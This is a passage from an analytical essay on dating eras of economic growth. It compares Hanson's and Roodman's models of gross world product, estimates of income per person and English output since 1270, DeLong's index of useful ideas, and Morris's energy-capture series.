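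Growth was already slowing when Hanson wrote. In DeLong's preferred series, it fell from 5.7% a year in the 1960s to 4.0% in the 1990s. Since then, the sum of exponentials has matched growth more closely than the CES model. It implies that GWP grew 2.4-fold from 2000 to 2019, while the CES model implies 2.7-fold. Actual growth was about 2.3-fold, with the same allowance for new goods.

Hanson also tested the date by fitting the models only to data up to 1900 and checking what they predicted for the twentieth century. The sum predicted a 35-fold rise in GWP, very close to the 37-fold rise in the preferred series. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the takeover in about 2060. Its doubling time for industry barely changed, at 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of speed. The sum's close match is less impressive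 because it depends on DeLong's new-goods adjustment, without which GWP rose 19-fold.

A simpler explanation for the late date is that industrialisation began in north-western Europe and took two centuries to reach most of the world's people. A model with a single worldwide transition has to represent all these separate takeoffs as one very slow change. The 2020 date then results from adding countries together, and gives little information about when any of them industrialised.

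### Brain size as an earlier mode

Both of Hanson's tables start before hunters, with the growth of animal brains from 550 million BC, when large numbers of animals first appear in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the 2/3 power of body volume doubled every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years, or about 16 times in all.

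This changes the quantity after the first mode, from the size of the largest animal brain to the total output of a species. Hanson accepts that brain size does not translate directly into output, but he includes it because economic growth had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. That is a good reason to think brains mattered, but it doesn't make a doubling of brain size comparable to a doubling of GWP.

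The change of quantity makes little difference to Hanson's forecast of the next mode's growth rate. If the next jump in speed matches one of the previous three in the CES model, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The 2.1-week figure comes from the jump between brains and hunters, and dropping it still leaves a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson forecasts when the next mode will arrive by assuming that industry will last for as many doublings of GWP as an earlier mode did. The next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if the guide is hunting or farming, and it arrives in 2072 if the guide is brain size. Only the 2072 date is still in the future, and it relies on counting doublings of brain size instead of GWP. Hanson also counts the doublings of each mode's own term while that term dominates, which gives 2067 and 2075 when brain size is left out and 2120 when it is included.

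The predicted speed depends much more on the choice of model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The sum of exponentials in the May 2000 version gives a similar range, from 0.05 to 4 years. Its slowest forecasts come from the small jumps on either side of the unidentified 58-year mode. The CES formula removes that mode and leaves only forecasts of about two weeks. The May version concludes that a very dramatic change "will likely" come within a century, while the passage from the paper in *A note on historical economic growth* has "could".

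In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later proposed testing the sequence against prehistory. He expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until it neared full farming speed about 5,000 years ago, with no comparable revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited finds that show complex behaviour began earlier, including stone-tipped spears and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they don't fit the CES model well because its growth rate stays close to the hunting rate until after 10,000 BC.

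### One accelerating curve

Roodman replaces the sequence of modes with a single process in which growth depends on the size of the economy. He chose gross world product (GWP) over population because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate, which he thinks is central to economic history. GWP also suits his model, which the technical paper describes, because in it society reinvests part of its output in the sources of further output. Population and output per person fit the model less well, since people need food and other goods to create more people, and output per person is not something people invest.

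An example in the blog post shows why such a process speeds up. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, like building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well makes both copies twice as productive, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large and adds four units to each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Output then rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first period.

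Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the size of the economy. Roodman drops that assumption and fits the following equation to GWP since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B + δ + random shocks

The constant *s* reflects investment, and δ reflects the gradual loss of productive capacity. *B* determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of GWP. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by almost half, and the next doubling takes about a third less time. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's series without the new-goods adjustment, finds a similar relationship, equivalent to a *B* between 0.5 and 0.75.

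If *B* is positive, GWP becomes infinite on a finite date, as population does in the curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960. Starting from GWP in 2019, Roodman estimates a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. In the fitted model, the chance of avoiding such an explosion is 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that random shocks would make it avoidable.

The shocks greatly affect the timing. In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, the median year of explosion is 1527, but one simulated history explodes by 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000. In this model, it is largely luck that fast growth arrived in the last few centuries.

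Roodman does not expect infinite output. His model ignores natural resources and assumes that innovations spread instantly. In a related simulation, he added resources that economic activity uses up, and output collapsed instead of exploding. He takes this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could go sharply up or down.

On this account, economic history hardly divides into eras. Roodman plots GWP with both axes logarithmic, measuring time backwards from 2047, and the data fall close to a straight line. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle ripples" on it. Any era boundary would then be a point where growth was briefly faster than the line implies, and only the size of the economy would distinguish the growth before it from the growth after it.

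Hanson had tried a similar curve and rejected it. His best hyperbola had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models, and reached infinity in 2004. But the hyperbola had fewer parameters than those models, and Hanson fitted it to two million years of data, most of them before the period that Roodman uses. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman criticised Hanson's paper for not systematically measuring how well its curves fit the data.

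Roodman's own checks are more informative than either comparison. He fitted the model to the data up to a given date, simulated many paths to the next one, and looked at where actual GWP fell among them. With data up to 1700, GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier acceleration. If the model were right, the values for three particular dates in a row would all be that high about once in 1,000 times. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past, which makes industry more than a random fluctuation even in the model least favourable to separate eras. The method can't determine whether farming began a separate era, because the early data are population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income.

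Roodman's model has overpredicted GWP since 1990, with four values in a row well below its median prediction. The gap has probably widened since he wrote. His straight line puts GWP at about $130 trillion in 2026, in 1990 prices, and growing by more than 8% a year. Actual GWP would be only about $90 trillion even if it had grown by a steady 3% a year since 2019.

Coefficient Giving attributes the slowdown to the demographic transition, which it dates to about 1880. From then on, more output no longer led to more people and so to more ideas, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI Impacts leaves open whether growth used to depend on the size of the economy or on the number of people in it. If it depended on the number of people, a slowdown would be expected, and GWP was the wrong explanatory variable.

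## Output per person

Output per person leaves out the growth that comes from adding people. It is also average income, since everything produced is income to somebody. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* measures it in international dollars, a hypothetical currency. One international dollar buys as much in any country and year as a US dollar bought in the United States in 2011.

### A single boundary

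On the usual account, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about 1800, and incomes have grown ever since. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, quotes two well-known versions of this account, though he thinks prosperity was rising long before 1800. The economist Robert Lucas put incomes in all traditional farming societies at around $400 to $800 a year. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC.

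John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1931 that there had been no "very great" change between 2000 BC and AD 1700, though he allowed that some periods were 50% or even 100% better than others. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) describe how later writers turned this into a claim of no change at all.

Maddison's world averages broadly fit the usual account. Income per person fell slightly in the first thousand years AD, and by 1700 it was only 32% higher than in AD 1. That rate implies one doubling every 4,300 years, but the figure means little because income never came close to doubling in that period. Growth was much faster after 1820. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which reports the latest update of Maddison's data, shows world income per person rising by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020. This is a nearly fourteenfold increase, or one doubling every 53 years.

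This series therefore has one era boundary, and farming doesn't appear in it as a growth mode. If anything, farming made people poorer. DeLong (2026) guesses in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* that ordinary people's incomes fell between the start of farming and about 1600. But under Malthusian conditions better methods lead to more people rather than higher incomes, so flat income is weak evidence that nothing was changing.

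The early figures are also weak. World incomes before AD 1, including those in DeLong's and Roodman's estimates, are mostly assumptions. The evidence for later centuries has improved. Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations for the years before 1820, and there are now nearly 2,800, though many of these are inferred from wages and the size of towns. Even recent estimates can be badly wrong. Combining a 2011 price benchmark with China's official growth rates put Chinese incomes between 1890 and the early 1950s well below subsistence, until the compilers adopted lower growth rates.

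### English output since 1270

England provides the most detailed test, because many of its medieval accounts survive. Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and three colleagues estimated its output for every year from 1270. *The Size of the Medieval Economy* (Broadberry 2024) explains their method. For crops, they multiplied the area sown by the yield per acre, relying heavily on manorial accounts, and subtracted the grain used for seed and fodder. For livestock, they multiplied the number of animals by the meat, milk and wool that each produced. They tracked tin output through tax receipts, woollen cloth through wool production minus wool exports, and government through its revenue.

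They then weighted farming, industry and services by their shares of the economy and divided the total by population, which they estimated from the number of tenants on individual manors. Some series rest on assumptions. Domestic service and housing, about a seventh of the economy in the early sixteenth century, are assumed to change in proportion to population, so they can't grow per person.

*British Economic Growth* finds that output per person grew by 0.20% a year in England from 1270 to 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Britain from 1700 to 1870. At the first rate, output per person doubles every 350 years, so English income more than doubled before the Industrial Revolution. An earlier paper by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) puts late medieval living standards well above "bare bones subsistence".

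Growth was uneven. *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone 2021) uses the same data to show that nearly all the growth before 1750 came in two half-centuries, at 0.57% a year in 1350–1400 and 0.79% in 1650–1700. Population fell in both. Income per person hardly grew in the rest of the period, so the average of 0.20% a year does not describe a growth mode.

Holland had a similar burst without any fall in population. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, its income per person rose by 56% while its population rose by 37%. Two centuries later, income per person was only 4% higher. A growth-rate rule that ignores how long growth lasts would date modern growth in Holland to the 1540s.

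Broadberry uses a stricter test from the economist Simon Kuznets, which requires population and output per person to rise together over a sustained period. By that test, modern growth in Britain began after 1700, about a century before the traditional date. Goldstone puts it after 1800, mainly because he doubts the figures that Broadberry's team gives for farming between 1750 and 1800. The team estimates that farm output per person rose by 5.5%, while three other estimates show a fall of between 25% and 35%. The team's figures also imply that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person a year in the 1800s, slightly more than the amount of beef and pork eaten per person in China in 2018. If farm output per person instead fell by 25%, growth in total output per person from the 1750s to the 1800s drops from 0.39% a year to 0.20%, about the average since 1270.

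Goldstone's case is strong for those fifty years, because evidence on diets and heights also points to a decline. It is weaker for 1650–1700. He argues that population growth at its earlier rate of about 0.6% a year would have wiped out the gains in income, but this assumes that the extra people would have added nothing to total output.

### The Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 reduced population but raised output per person. By Broadberry's estimates, population fell by 46%, from 4.81 million in 1348 to 2.60 million in 1351. The survivors had more land and equipment each, and even people who owned nothing could demand higher wages. Output per person soon rose by 30%, so total output fell by about 30%. More outbreaks followed, and population kept falling for a century.

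| | 1086–1348 | 1348–1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | up 180% | down 60% |
| Total output | up 180% | down 45% |
| Output per person | roughly unchanged | up 40% |

Output per person grew by 0.54% a year between the 1340s and the 1400s, faster than the 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which includes the Industrial Revolution. A historian who applied the growth-rate rule to this series alone could date modern growth to the plague, even though population and total output fell in the same years. Kuznets's requirement that population and income rise together rules out such cases, because a country can't sustain growth in income per person through population loss.

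Broadberry considers the plague a first step towards modern growth, because output per person stayed high when population recovered. Daily wages, however, rose until about 1450 and then fell back as the number of workers grew. Broadberry attributes the difference mainly to people working many more days per year in later centuries than they did just after the plague. This extra work raises output per person, and so counts as growth, even if people produce no more per day.

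### When productivity began to grow

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, try to separate better methods from changes in the number of people sharing the land. In their simplest model, employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output:

W = (1 − θ) × A × (Z/L)^θ

Here *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. The power *θ* measures how much crowding on the land reduces wages. Taking logarithms gives:

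log W = constant + log A − θ × log L

This equation gives productivity from data on wages and population and a value for *θ*. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate *θ* from the Black Death, which cut the workforce so suddenly that they attribute the whole change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s to the loss of workers. This gives a *θ* of 0.70, so a 1% fall in the number of workers raises wages by about 0.7%.

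England's wages and population show the basic pattern even without a model. By 1630, after the plagues and the recovery, both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income. It also lets land become less important after 1760, as coal replaced firewood and draught animals, both of which needed land. In this version, productivity did not grow from 1250 to 1600. It then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860, rates that imply doubling times of about 350 and 140 years.

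The starting date is more certain than the growth rates. All the versions make 1600 the most likely decade, but the simplest has productivity growing by 4% and then 19% a decade, because it counts reduced dependence on land as higher productivity. A draft by Bouscasse and colleagues (2023) also dates the start of growth to 1600, with rates of 3% and then 6%. But the model assumes a second change in 1810 and only allows the first to fall between 1550 and 1800, so it could not have found a start in 1400. In the simplest version, the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60%.

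Output per person can miss growth of this kind for a long time. Productivity rose throughout the eighteenth century, yet real wages slipped between 1730 and 1800 because population was growing so fast. Bouscasse and colleagues derive the wage that the economy eventually settles at:

log W = μ/(θγ) + constant

Population growth responds to income with strength *γ*, so steady productivity growth of *μ* per decade raises income to a higher level but does not keep it growing. With the pre-industrial estimates, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages, after which population growth absorbs any further gains.

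That process was slow in England. Doubling incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, and after a plague, the population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half its losses. So incomes could stay well above subsistence for centuries even though the economy had not permanently escaped Malthusian conditions. This undermines the claim that everyone before 1800 was equally poor, but it is consistent with most of the theory behind that claim.

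| What began to grow | Place | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | England | about 1600 |
| Population and output per person together (Broadberry) | Britain | after 1700 |
| The same, with lower farm output (Goldstone) | Britain | after 1800 |
| Output per person (Maddison Project) | World | after 1820 |

Bouscasse and colleagues move the start of growth in England back two centuries from the traditional date of 1800, and Broadberry moves it back one. Neither revision changes the date for the world, because England had too few people to affect the world average much.

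### The frontier and the world average

At the frontier, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870, doubling every 35 years. This has lasted for more than four doublings, so it fits the definition of a growth mode better than anything in the population or GWP series.

It is less clear which country was at the frontier early in this period. Maddison's original estimates had the United States overtaking Britain in the early twentieth century, but the latest version puts them level in 1880. American incomes were probably higher than British ones in the eighteenth century too, but only if the American average excludes indigenous people.

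Gross world product, by contrast, has grown faster and faster over most of the past 10,000 years. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson explains both patterns with a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output further. While the loop worked, labour, capital and technology all grew as output grew. Doubling all three more than doubles output, so growth accelerated.

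The demographic transition broke the feedback loop between output and population in the late nineteenth century. Capital and technology still grew with output, but doubling those two alone at most doubles output, so growth at the frontier stopped accelerating.

Davidson also needs to explain why growth held steady instead of fading. The explanation he favours is that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, while the number of researchers keeps growing. A simple version is:

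growth rate of technology = c × R/A^φ

Here *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant and *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Technology's growth rate stays constant only if *R* grows as fast as *A*^φ, and that rate then equals the growth rate of *R* divided by *φ*. If *φ* were 2, for example, a 4% yearly rise in the number of researchers would keep technology growing at 2% a year.

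Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that models of this type correctly explain recent steady growth. They imply that growth will slow as population growth slows and researchers become harder to add. Their main difficulty, shared by nearly all models of steady growth, is that some quantity must take exactly the right value. In this case, the number of researchers must grow at a constant rate. One alternative avoids this by assuming that new firms spread research effort more thinly as the economy grows. But it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than population, which Davidson finds implausible.

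The feedback loop does not fully explain growth over the past 150 years. GWP growth kept rising after frontier growth had levelled off, and peaked in 1950–1973. By then the frontier countries had long since been through the demographic transition, but population was growing fast in poorer countries. Many countries were also catching up, so output per person grew faster worldwide than in the United States.

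### DeLong's index of useful ideas

DeLong has proposed a compromise between total output and output per person. He wants to measure the stock of useful ideas about how to make things and organise people. Output per person understates this when population is growing, because each person has fewer natural resources to work with. Total output overstates it, because extra people produce more even with the same ideas. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, therefore multiplies output per person by the square root of population:

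H = y × √P

growth of H = growth of y + ½ × growth of P

The square root is a power of ½. A power of 0 would give output per person, and a power of 1 would give GWP. The table shows the growth rates for several powers, in % a year, based on Maddison's figures.

| Period | 0 (per person) | ⅓ | ½ (DeLong) | 0.7 | 1 (GWP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
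| 1820–1870 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.86 | 2.11 |

The growth rate of DeLong's index nearly doubles after 1500, while that of output per person has no such rise. After 1820, the growth rate rises fourfold for DeLong's index, elevenfold for output per person and threefold for GWP. The largest jump comes in 1820 whichever power is used.

DeLong puts the main boundary in 1870. By his estimates, the index grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1770, 0.33% from 1770 to 1870 and at least 2.1% since. These rates imply doubling times of about 410, 210 and 33 years. The index also has an earlier boundary around 3000 BC, some 5,000 years after farming began, where growth rises from 0.005% to 0.03% a year. But the early figures depend on the same uncertain population estimates as every other series.

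DeLong calls all these numbers guesses, and his estimates have changed. In early 2026, he put growth for 1775–1875 at 80% a century, or 0.59% a year. A few months earlier, he had given 0.33% a year for almost the same period. With the higher figure, the jump in the growth rate around 1870 is less than fourfold instead of more than sixfold.

He would not insist on the square root either, and asks critics for a better idea. The power represents how much income falls when population rises and ideas stay the same. It can be estimated from the Black Death, which killed people but presumably destroyed few ideas, so the right power should leave the index about the same before and after. With a power of ½, England's index falls by 12% between 1348 and 1450. Keeping it constant would take a power of 0.36 with Broadberry's figures for output per person, and 0.70 with the daily wages used by Bouscasse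 and colleagues. Much of the gap may come from people working fewer days after the plague, which held down yearly output but not daily pay.

DeLong's ½ is a reasonable middle value for medieval England, but no fixed power suits all of history, because population growth reduced income less as land became less important. The estimates from Bouscasse and colleagues imply that the right power, once capital has adjusted, fell from 0.70 before 1760 to about 0.45 by 1860. It is probably even lower today, in which case DeLong's index gives too much weight to recent population growth. In 1950–1973, the index grows by 3.9% a year with a power of ½, but would grow by 3.1% with a power of 0.1.

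Simply lowering the power over time would not work, because the level of the index would depend on whether population is counted in people or in millions. Bouscasse and colleagues faced a similar problem when land's importance changed in their model, and solved it by comparing how much the methods of two successive decades would produce from the same land, capital and labour.

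## Energy capture

Measures of income need prices, which nobody recorded for most of history. Energy can be compared across centuries without them, because a kilocalorie is a fixed amount of heat. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) counts three things as energy capture: food, including feed for farm animals; fuel, from wood and coal to wind, water and nuclear power; and raw materials for building, metalwork, pottery and clothing. He expresses the total in kilocalories per person per day. A human body uses roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, or about 100 watts, while the average American captured 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000.

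### Food, fuel and useful work

People can't live for long on much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day, or healthily on much more than 3,000, so the energy they eat hardly varies. Morris's measure of food energy varies more because it includes animal feed, and it takes about ten calories of feed to produce one calorie of meat. By this measure, a meat-rich modern diet represents about 10,000 kilocalories a day. The rest of the increase in energy capture has come from fuel and materials.

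Morris uses the distinction between food and non-food energy to answer the claim that nobody became better off before 1800. Until the nineteenth century, people had few ways to turn extra fuel or timber into extra food. Population growth could therefore keep diets poor while houses, clothes and tools improved. In 1700, adults in north-western Europe were about as tall as in 1400, but they had better houses and many more household goods.

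Energy statistics also distinguish primary energy from useful energy. Primary energy is what people take from nature, such as the heat content of coal. Useful energy is the warmth, motion or light that they get from it after losses along the way:

useful energy = primary energy × efficiency

Useful energy can therefore grow while primary energy stays constant. Useful energy would be the better guide to what people can do, but Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* explains that the long world series cover only primary energy, because records of the later stages exist only for some countries and recent periods.

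Even primary energy depends on a convention. A dam or a solar panel burns no fuel, so statisticians have to decide how much fuel its electricity counts as. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *world energy consumption 1800 2000 results* compares two series of world energy consumption. They nearly agree for 1960, at about 3,300 million tonnes of oil equivalent, but differ by 16% for 2000, largely because they convert this kind of electricity differently.

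### The argument for putting energy first

Morris argues in his 2022 paper on prosperity that energy underlies every other measure of it. The argument has four steps:

1. Any complex structure decays unless it draws in energy from outside.
2. A human being is such a structure, and needs about 2,000 kilocalories a day.
3. Everything else that people value, from churches to hospitals, takes energy beyond that minimum.
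4. Prosperity, however people define it, therefore depends on how much surplus energy they capture.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that people need energy for everything they do, not that twice the energy makes them twice as prosperous. That would follow only if people always used energy equally well. Morris defines growth in prosperity as capturing more energy, using it more efficiently and finding new uses for it, but his figures measure only the amount captured. He writes that he found no straightforward way to include efficiency, and expects that including it would strengthen the pattern.

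Morris was more cautious in his earlier work. In 2010 he rejected energy as a sole measure of social development because it "distorts the shape of history" after the Industrial Revolution. During the twentieth century, energy per person in the leading Western region rose 2.5-fold, while the largest city grew about fourfold, his score for war-making capacity rose fiftyfold, and his score for information technology rose eightyfold.

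### From 4,000 kilocalories to 230,000

The geoscientist Earl Cook made the first long-run estimates of energy use in 1971, but gave no sources for them. He estimated that daily use per person rose from about 2,000 kilocalories among early human ancestors to 12,000 among the first farmers of south-west Asia, 26,000 in north-western Europe around 1400, 77,000 in western Europe around 1860 and 230,000 in North America in his own time.

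Morris started with Cook's figures and checked them against archaeology, texts and studies of modern foragers. He estimated energy capture since 14,000 BC for a Western and an Eastern "core", meaning the most developed part of each region at the time. The Western core starts in south-west Asia, includes Italy under the Roman Empire and ends in the United States, while the Eastern core stays in China until Japan joins it. The doubling times below are calculated from his tables.

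| Interval | West (kcal per person per day) | Doubling time (years) | East (kcal per person per day) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000–10,000 BC | 4,000 to 5,000 | 12,400 | 4,000 to 4,000 | no growth |
| 10,000–6000 BC | 5,000 to 7,000 | 8,200 | 4,000 to 6,000 | 6,800 |
| 6000–3000 BC | 7,000 to 12,000 | 3,900 | 6,000 to 8,000 | 7,200 |
| 3000 BC–AD 1 | 12,000 to 31,000 | 2,200 | 8,000 to 27,000 | 1,700 |
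| AD 1–1600 | 31,000 to 29,000 | no growth | 27,000 to 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1600–1800 | 29,000 to 38,000 | 510 | 31,000 to 36,000 | 930 |
| 1800–1900 | 38,000 to 92,000 | 78 | 36,000 to 49,000 | 225 |
| 1900–2000 | 92,000 to 230,000 | 76 | 49,000 to 104,000 | 92 |

In the 2022 paper, Morris combines the two regions by taking the higher figure at each date and finds four accelerations. The first came around 6000 BC with the plough, which let a family farm two or three times as much land. Growth sped up again around 3000 BC with the first governments, around 1600 with trade between continents, and around 1800 with fossil fuels. He also finds long declines, from 1200 to 1000 BC and from AD 100 to 600. The Western figure fell from 31,000 to 25,000 kilocalories between AD 100 and 700.

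He estimates that energy capture doubled every 2,500 years from 10,000 BC to 1800, and has doubled about every 75 years since. His table for the West fits the 75-year figure, but implies a doubling time of about 4,000 years before 1800.

Only the last of the four accelerations is a clear era boundary by the growth-rate rule. Farming didn't produce a sudden break in either region. Growth in the West picked up in several steps over thousands of years, and Eastern growth didn't speed up until after 3000 BC, so the first two accelerations came at different times in the two regions. Even the move to fossil fuels came about a century later in the East. After that move, the Western doubling time stayed close to 77 years for two centuries, which looks like a growth mode, although growth changed in the last decades of the twentieth century in a way that can't be seen in the century's average.

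### How Morris reaches a figure for Rome

The figure of 31,000 kilocalories for Roman Italy is important to this account because it is close to the figure for north-western Europe in 1700. It therefore supports Morris's view that farming societies could not exceed slightly more than 30,000 kilocalories without fossil fuels.

Morris begins with the historian Walter Scheidel's calculations of how much wheat a day's wage could buy. The Roman data points average about 25,000 kilocalories a day, but they range from 12,000 to 43,000 and cover few occupations.

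Estimates of Roman output per person are much lower. Economic historians usually start with the food people needed and add a percentage for everything else. They add at most 75%, and even the higher estimates for Italy come to less than 13,000 kilocalories.

Morris thinks 75% is far too low. Farming societies in cool climates often burned up to 2.5 tonnes of wood, straw and other plant matter per person a year, which he converts to between 12,000 and 22,000 kilocalories a day. Cook's figures for late medieval Europe imply an addition of more than 300%. There is also evidence of unusually high consumption in Roman Italy, including large houses, heavy lead pollution and a dump in Rome that contains 25 million oil jars. Morris therefore suspects the right addition is about 400%, for a total of 31,000 kilocalories a day.

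That total implies about 6,200 kilocalories of food and feed. Adding 300% to the same amount would give a total of about 25,000, and adding 75% would give about 11,000. The archaeology is good evidence that Italy was rich for its time, but it can't show whether the right addition is 400% or 300%.

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil put modern American energy use at 30 to 50 times the Roman level, which implies only 4,600 to 7,700 kilocalories for the Romans. Morris replies that this conflicts with the archaeology and with Smil's earlier estimates, in which eighteenth-century north-western Europeans burned several times as much fuel as Smil now allows the Romans for everything except food. This reply is persuasive against the lowest figures. But even if Smil's highest figure, 7,700, were right, energy per person would have doubled about every 780 years between AD 100 and 1700, and there would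 have been no long stagnation.

Malanima (2013), in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, disagrees with Morris more fundamentally, and argues that all farming societies from the fifth millennium BC to the nineteenth century had the same energy system of food, firewood and fodder, and used about the same amount of energy per person. If so, energy capture per person marks only one boundary between eras, as output per person does, and most of the earlier accelerations Morris describes never happened.

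Modern figures also suggest that Morris's early estimates are high, or at least include more than other researchers' estimates do. *A World Energy Revolution* (Malanima 2019) estimates average consumption in Africa in 2016 at 22,000 to 23,000 kilocalories, well below Morris's figure for Roman Italy.

World totals point the same way. According to Encyclopédie de l'énergie, the world's 889 million people in 1800 used 0.34 tonnes of oil equivalent each, or about 9,400 kilocalories a day. Morris gives 36,000 for northern and coastal China and Japan, where roughly a quarter of humanity lived. At that rate, the region alone would have used nearly all the world's energy. Morris counts building timber and other materials that energy statistics normally leave out, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

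### Objections to the rest of the series

Gregory Clark has objected to how Morris treats foragers, arguing that the hunters of 10,000 BC ate mostly meat, from wild animals that had eaten huge quantities of plants. Morris replies that plant remains and bone chemistry now show that foragers ate a wide range of plants, as even Neanderthals did.

This answers the claim that foragers ate mostly meat, but the problem remains even if they ate much less of it. Suppose a forager ate 2,000 kilocalories a day, a quarter of them from meat. At ten calories of feed per calorie of meat, the food alone would represent 6,500 kilocalories. Adding Morris's 2,000 for fuel and materials gives 8,500, more than he allows for the early farmers of 5000 BC. Morris avoids this by counting only feed that people give to animals. But then energy capture rises when people tame their animals, even if people eat no more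 meat.

The prehistoric accelerations also depend heavily on judgement. Morris cut Cook's figure for 5000 BC from 12,000 to 8,000 kilocalories, partly because growth at Cook's pace would have brought the late Bronze Age to 30,000, almost level with Rome. He also thinks archaeology rules out slower growth after 5000 BC than before. These reasons are sensible, but they mean he chose the figures partly so that growth would speed up. He writes that he has "no firm basis" for the small rise he assumes before 10,800 BC.

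Morris considers systematic errors of more than 20% unlikely. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, finds this margin hard to judge, given the mixture of sources and methods. He is reassured that the sizes of the largest cities give much the same picture of when East or West was ahead, but that comparison doesn't test how fast energy capture grew.

An error that raises every figure by 20% doesn't affect dating, because it leaves all the doubling times unchanged. Uneven errors do change them. If the Western figure for 1600 is 10% too low and the one for 1800 is 10% too high, correcting them lengthens the doubling time between those dates from 510 years to about 2,000 and nearly eliminates the acceleration of 1600. Correcting errors of the same size in the figures for 1800 and 1900 lengthens that doubling time only from 78 years to about 100.

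Morris's nineteenth-century figures are also puzzling. He estimates that fossil fuels rose from 7,000 to 41,000 kilocalories per person in the Western core, and that wood and other non-food plant matter rose from 25,000 to 43,000. Yet he writes that much of the century's industrial output went towards replacing plant matter and muscle power. If non-food plant matter had stayed at 25,000, the total for 1900 would be 74,000 and the doubling time about 104 years, so the break around 1800 would still be obvious.

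### World energy use

Total energy capture is energy per person multiplied by population, and before 1800 it follows population closely. Between 5000 BC and AD 1, population doubled about five times on Kremer's figures, while energy per person in the West doubled about twice on Morris's. Even if energy per person had grown as fast worldwide as in the West, most of the growth in total energy would have come from population growth, and its timing would depend on the same doubtful population estimates.

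The evidence is much better after 1800. Malanima finds that world energy use rose by a factor of 3.5 to 4 between 1820 and 1913, and energy use per person by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Those ranges imply doubling times of about 50 years for the total and 70 to 93 years per person. Gross world product rose 1% for every 1% rise in energy use, so energy and output give almost the same dates for this period.

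Afterwards, energy use grew more slowly than output. The totals in Encyclopédie de l'énergie imply that world energy use doubled about every 16 years in the 1950s and every 24 to 27 years between 1960 and 2000. From 1960 to 2000 it therefore grew by 2.6% to 2.9% a year, compared with about 3.7% for gross world product on Maddison's figures.

Energy has one great advantage for dating, which is that the crossover rule works on it directly. Hanson had to infer the old and new parts of the economy by fitting curves, but energy statistics list wood and coal separately. Ruggeri, in *The Great Energy Transformation*, uses Malanima's tables to calculate the share of fossil fuels in each region:

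| Region | Fossil share in 1900 | Fossil share in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 87% | 91% |
| North America | 69% | 93% |
| Asia | 6% | 49% |
| Africa | 2% | 48% |
| World | 56% | 79% |

By this rule, the fossil-fuel era began before 1900 in western Europe and in the world as a whole, but only after 1960 in Asia and Africa. Morris's breakdown gives a later date for the West, because fossil fuels supply only 45% of his total for 1900. His large estimate for plant matter accounts for the difference.

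### When energy stops tracking ability

A 60-watt filament bulb and a 9-watt LED give about the same amount of light. If a power station turns 40% of its fuel into electricity, the filament bulb needs 150 watts of primary energy and the LED about 23. A household that replaces its bulbs therefore cuts the energy it captures for lighting by 85%. This appears as a decline in an energy series, although the household has as much light as before and money left over. People may respond by lighting more rooms for longer, but they would need more than six times as much light to use as much energy as before.

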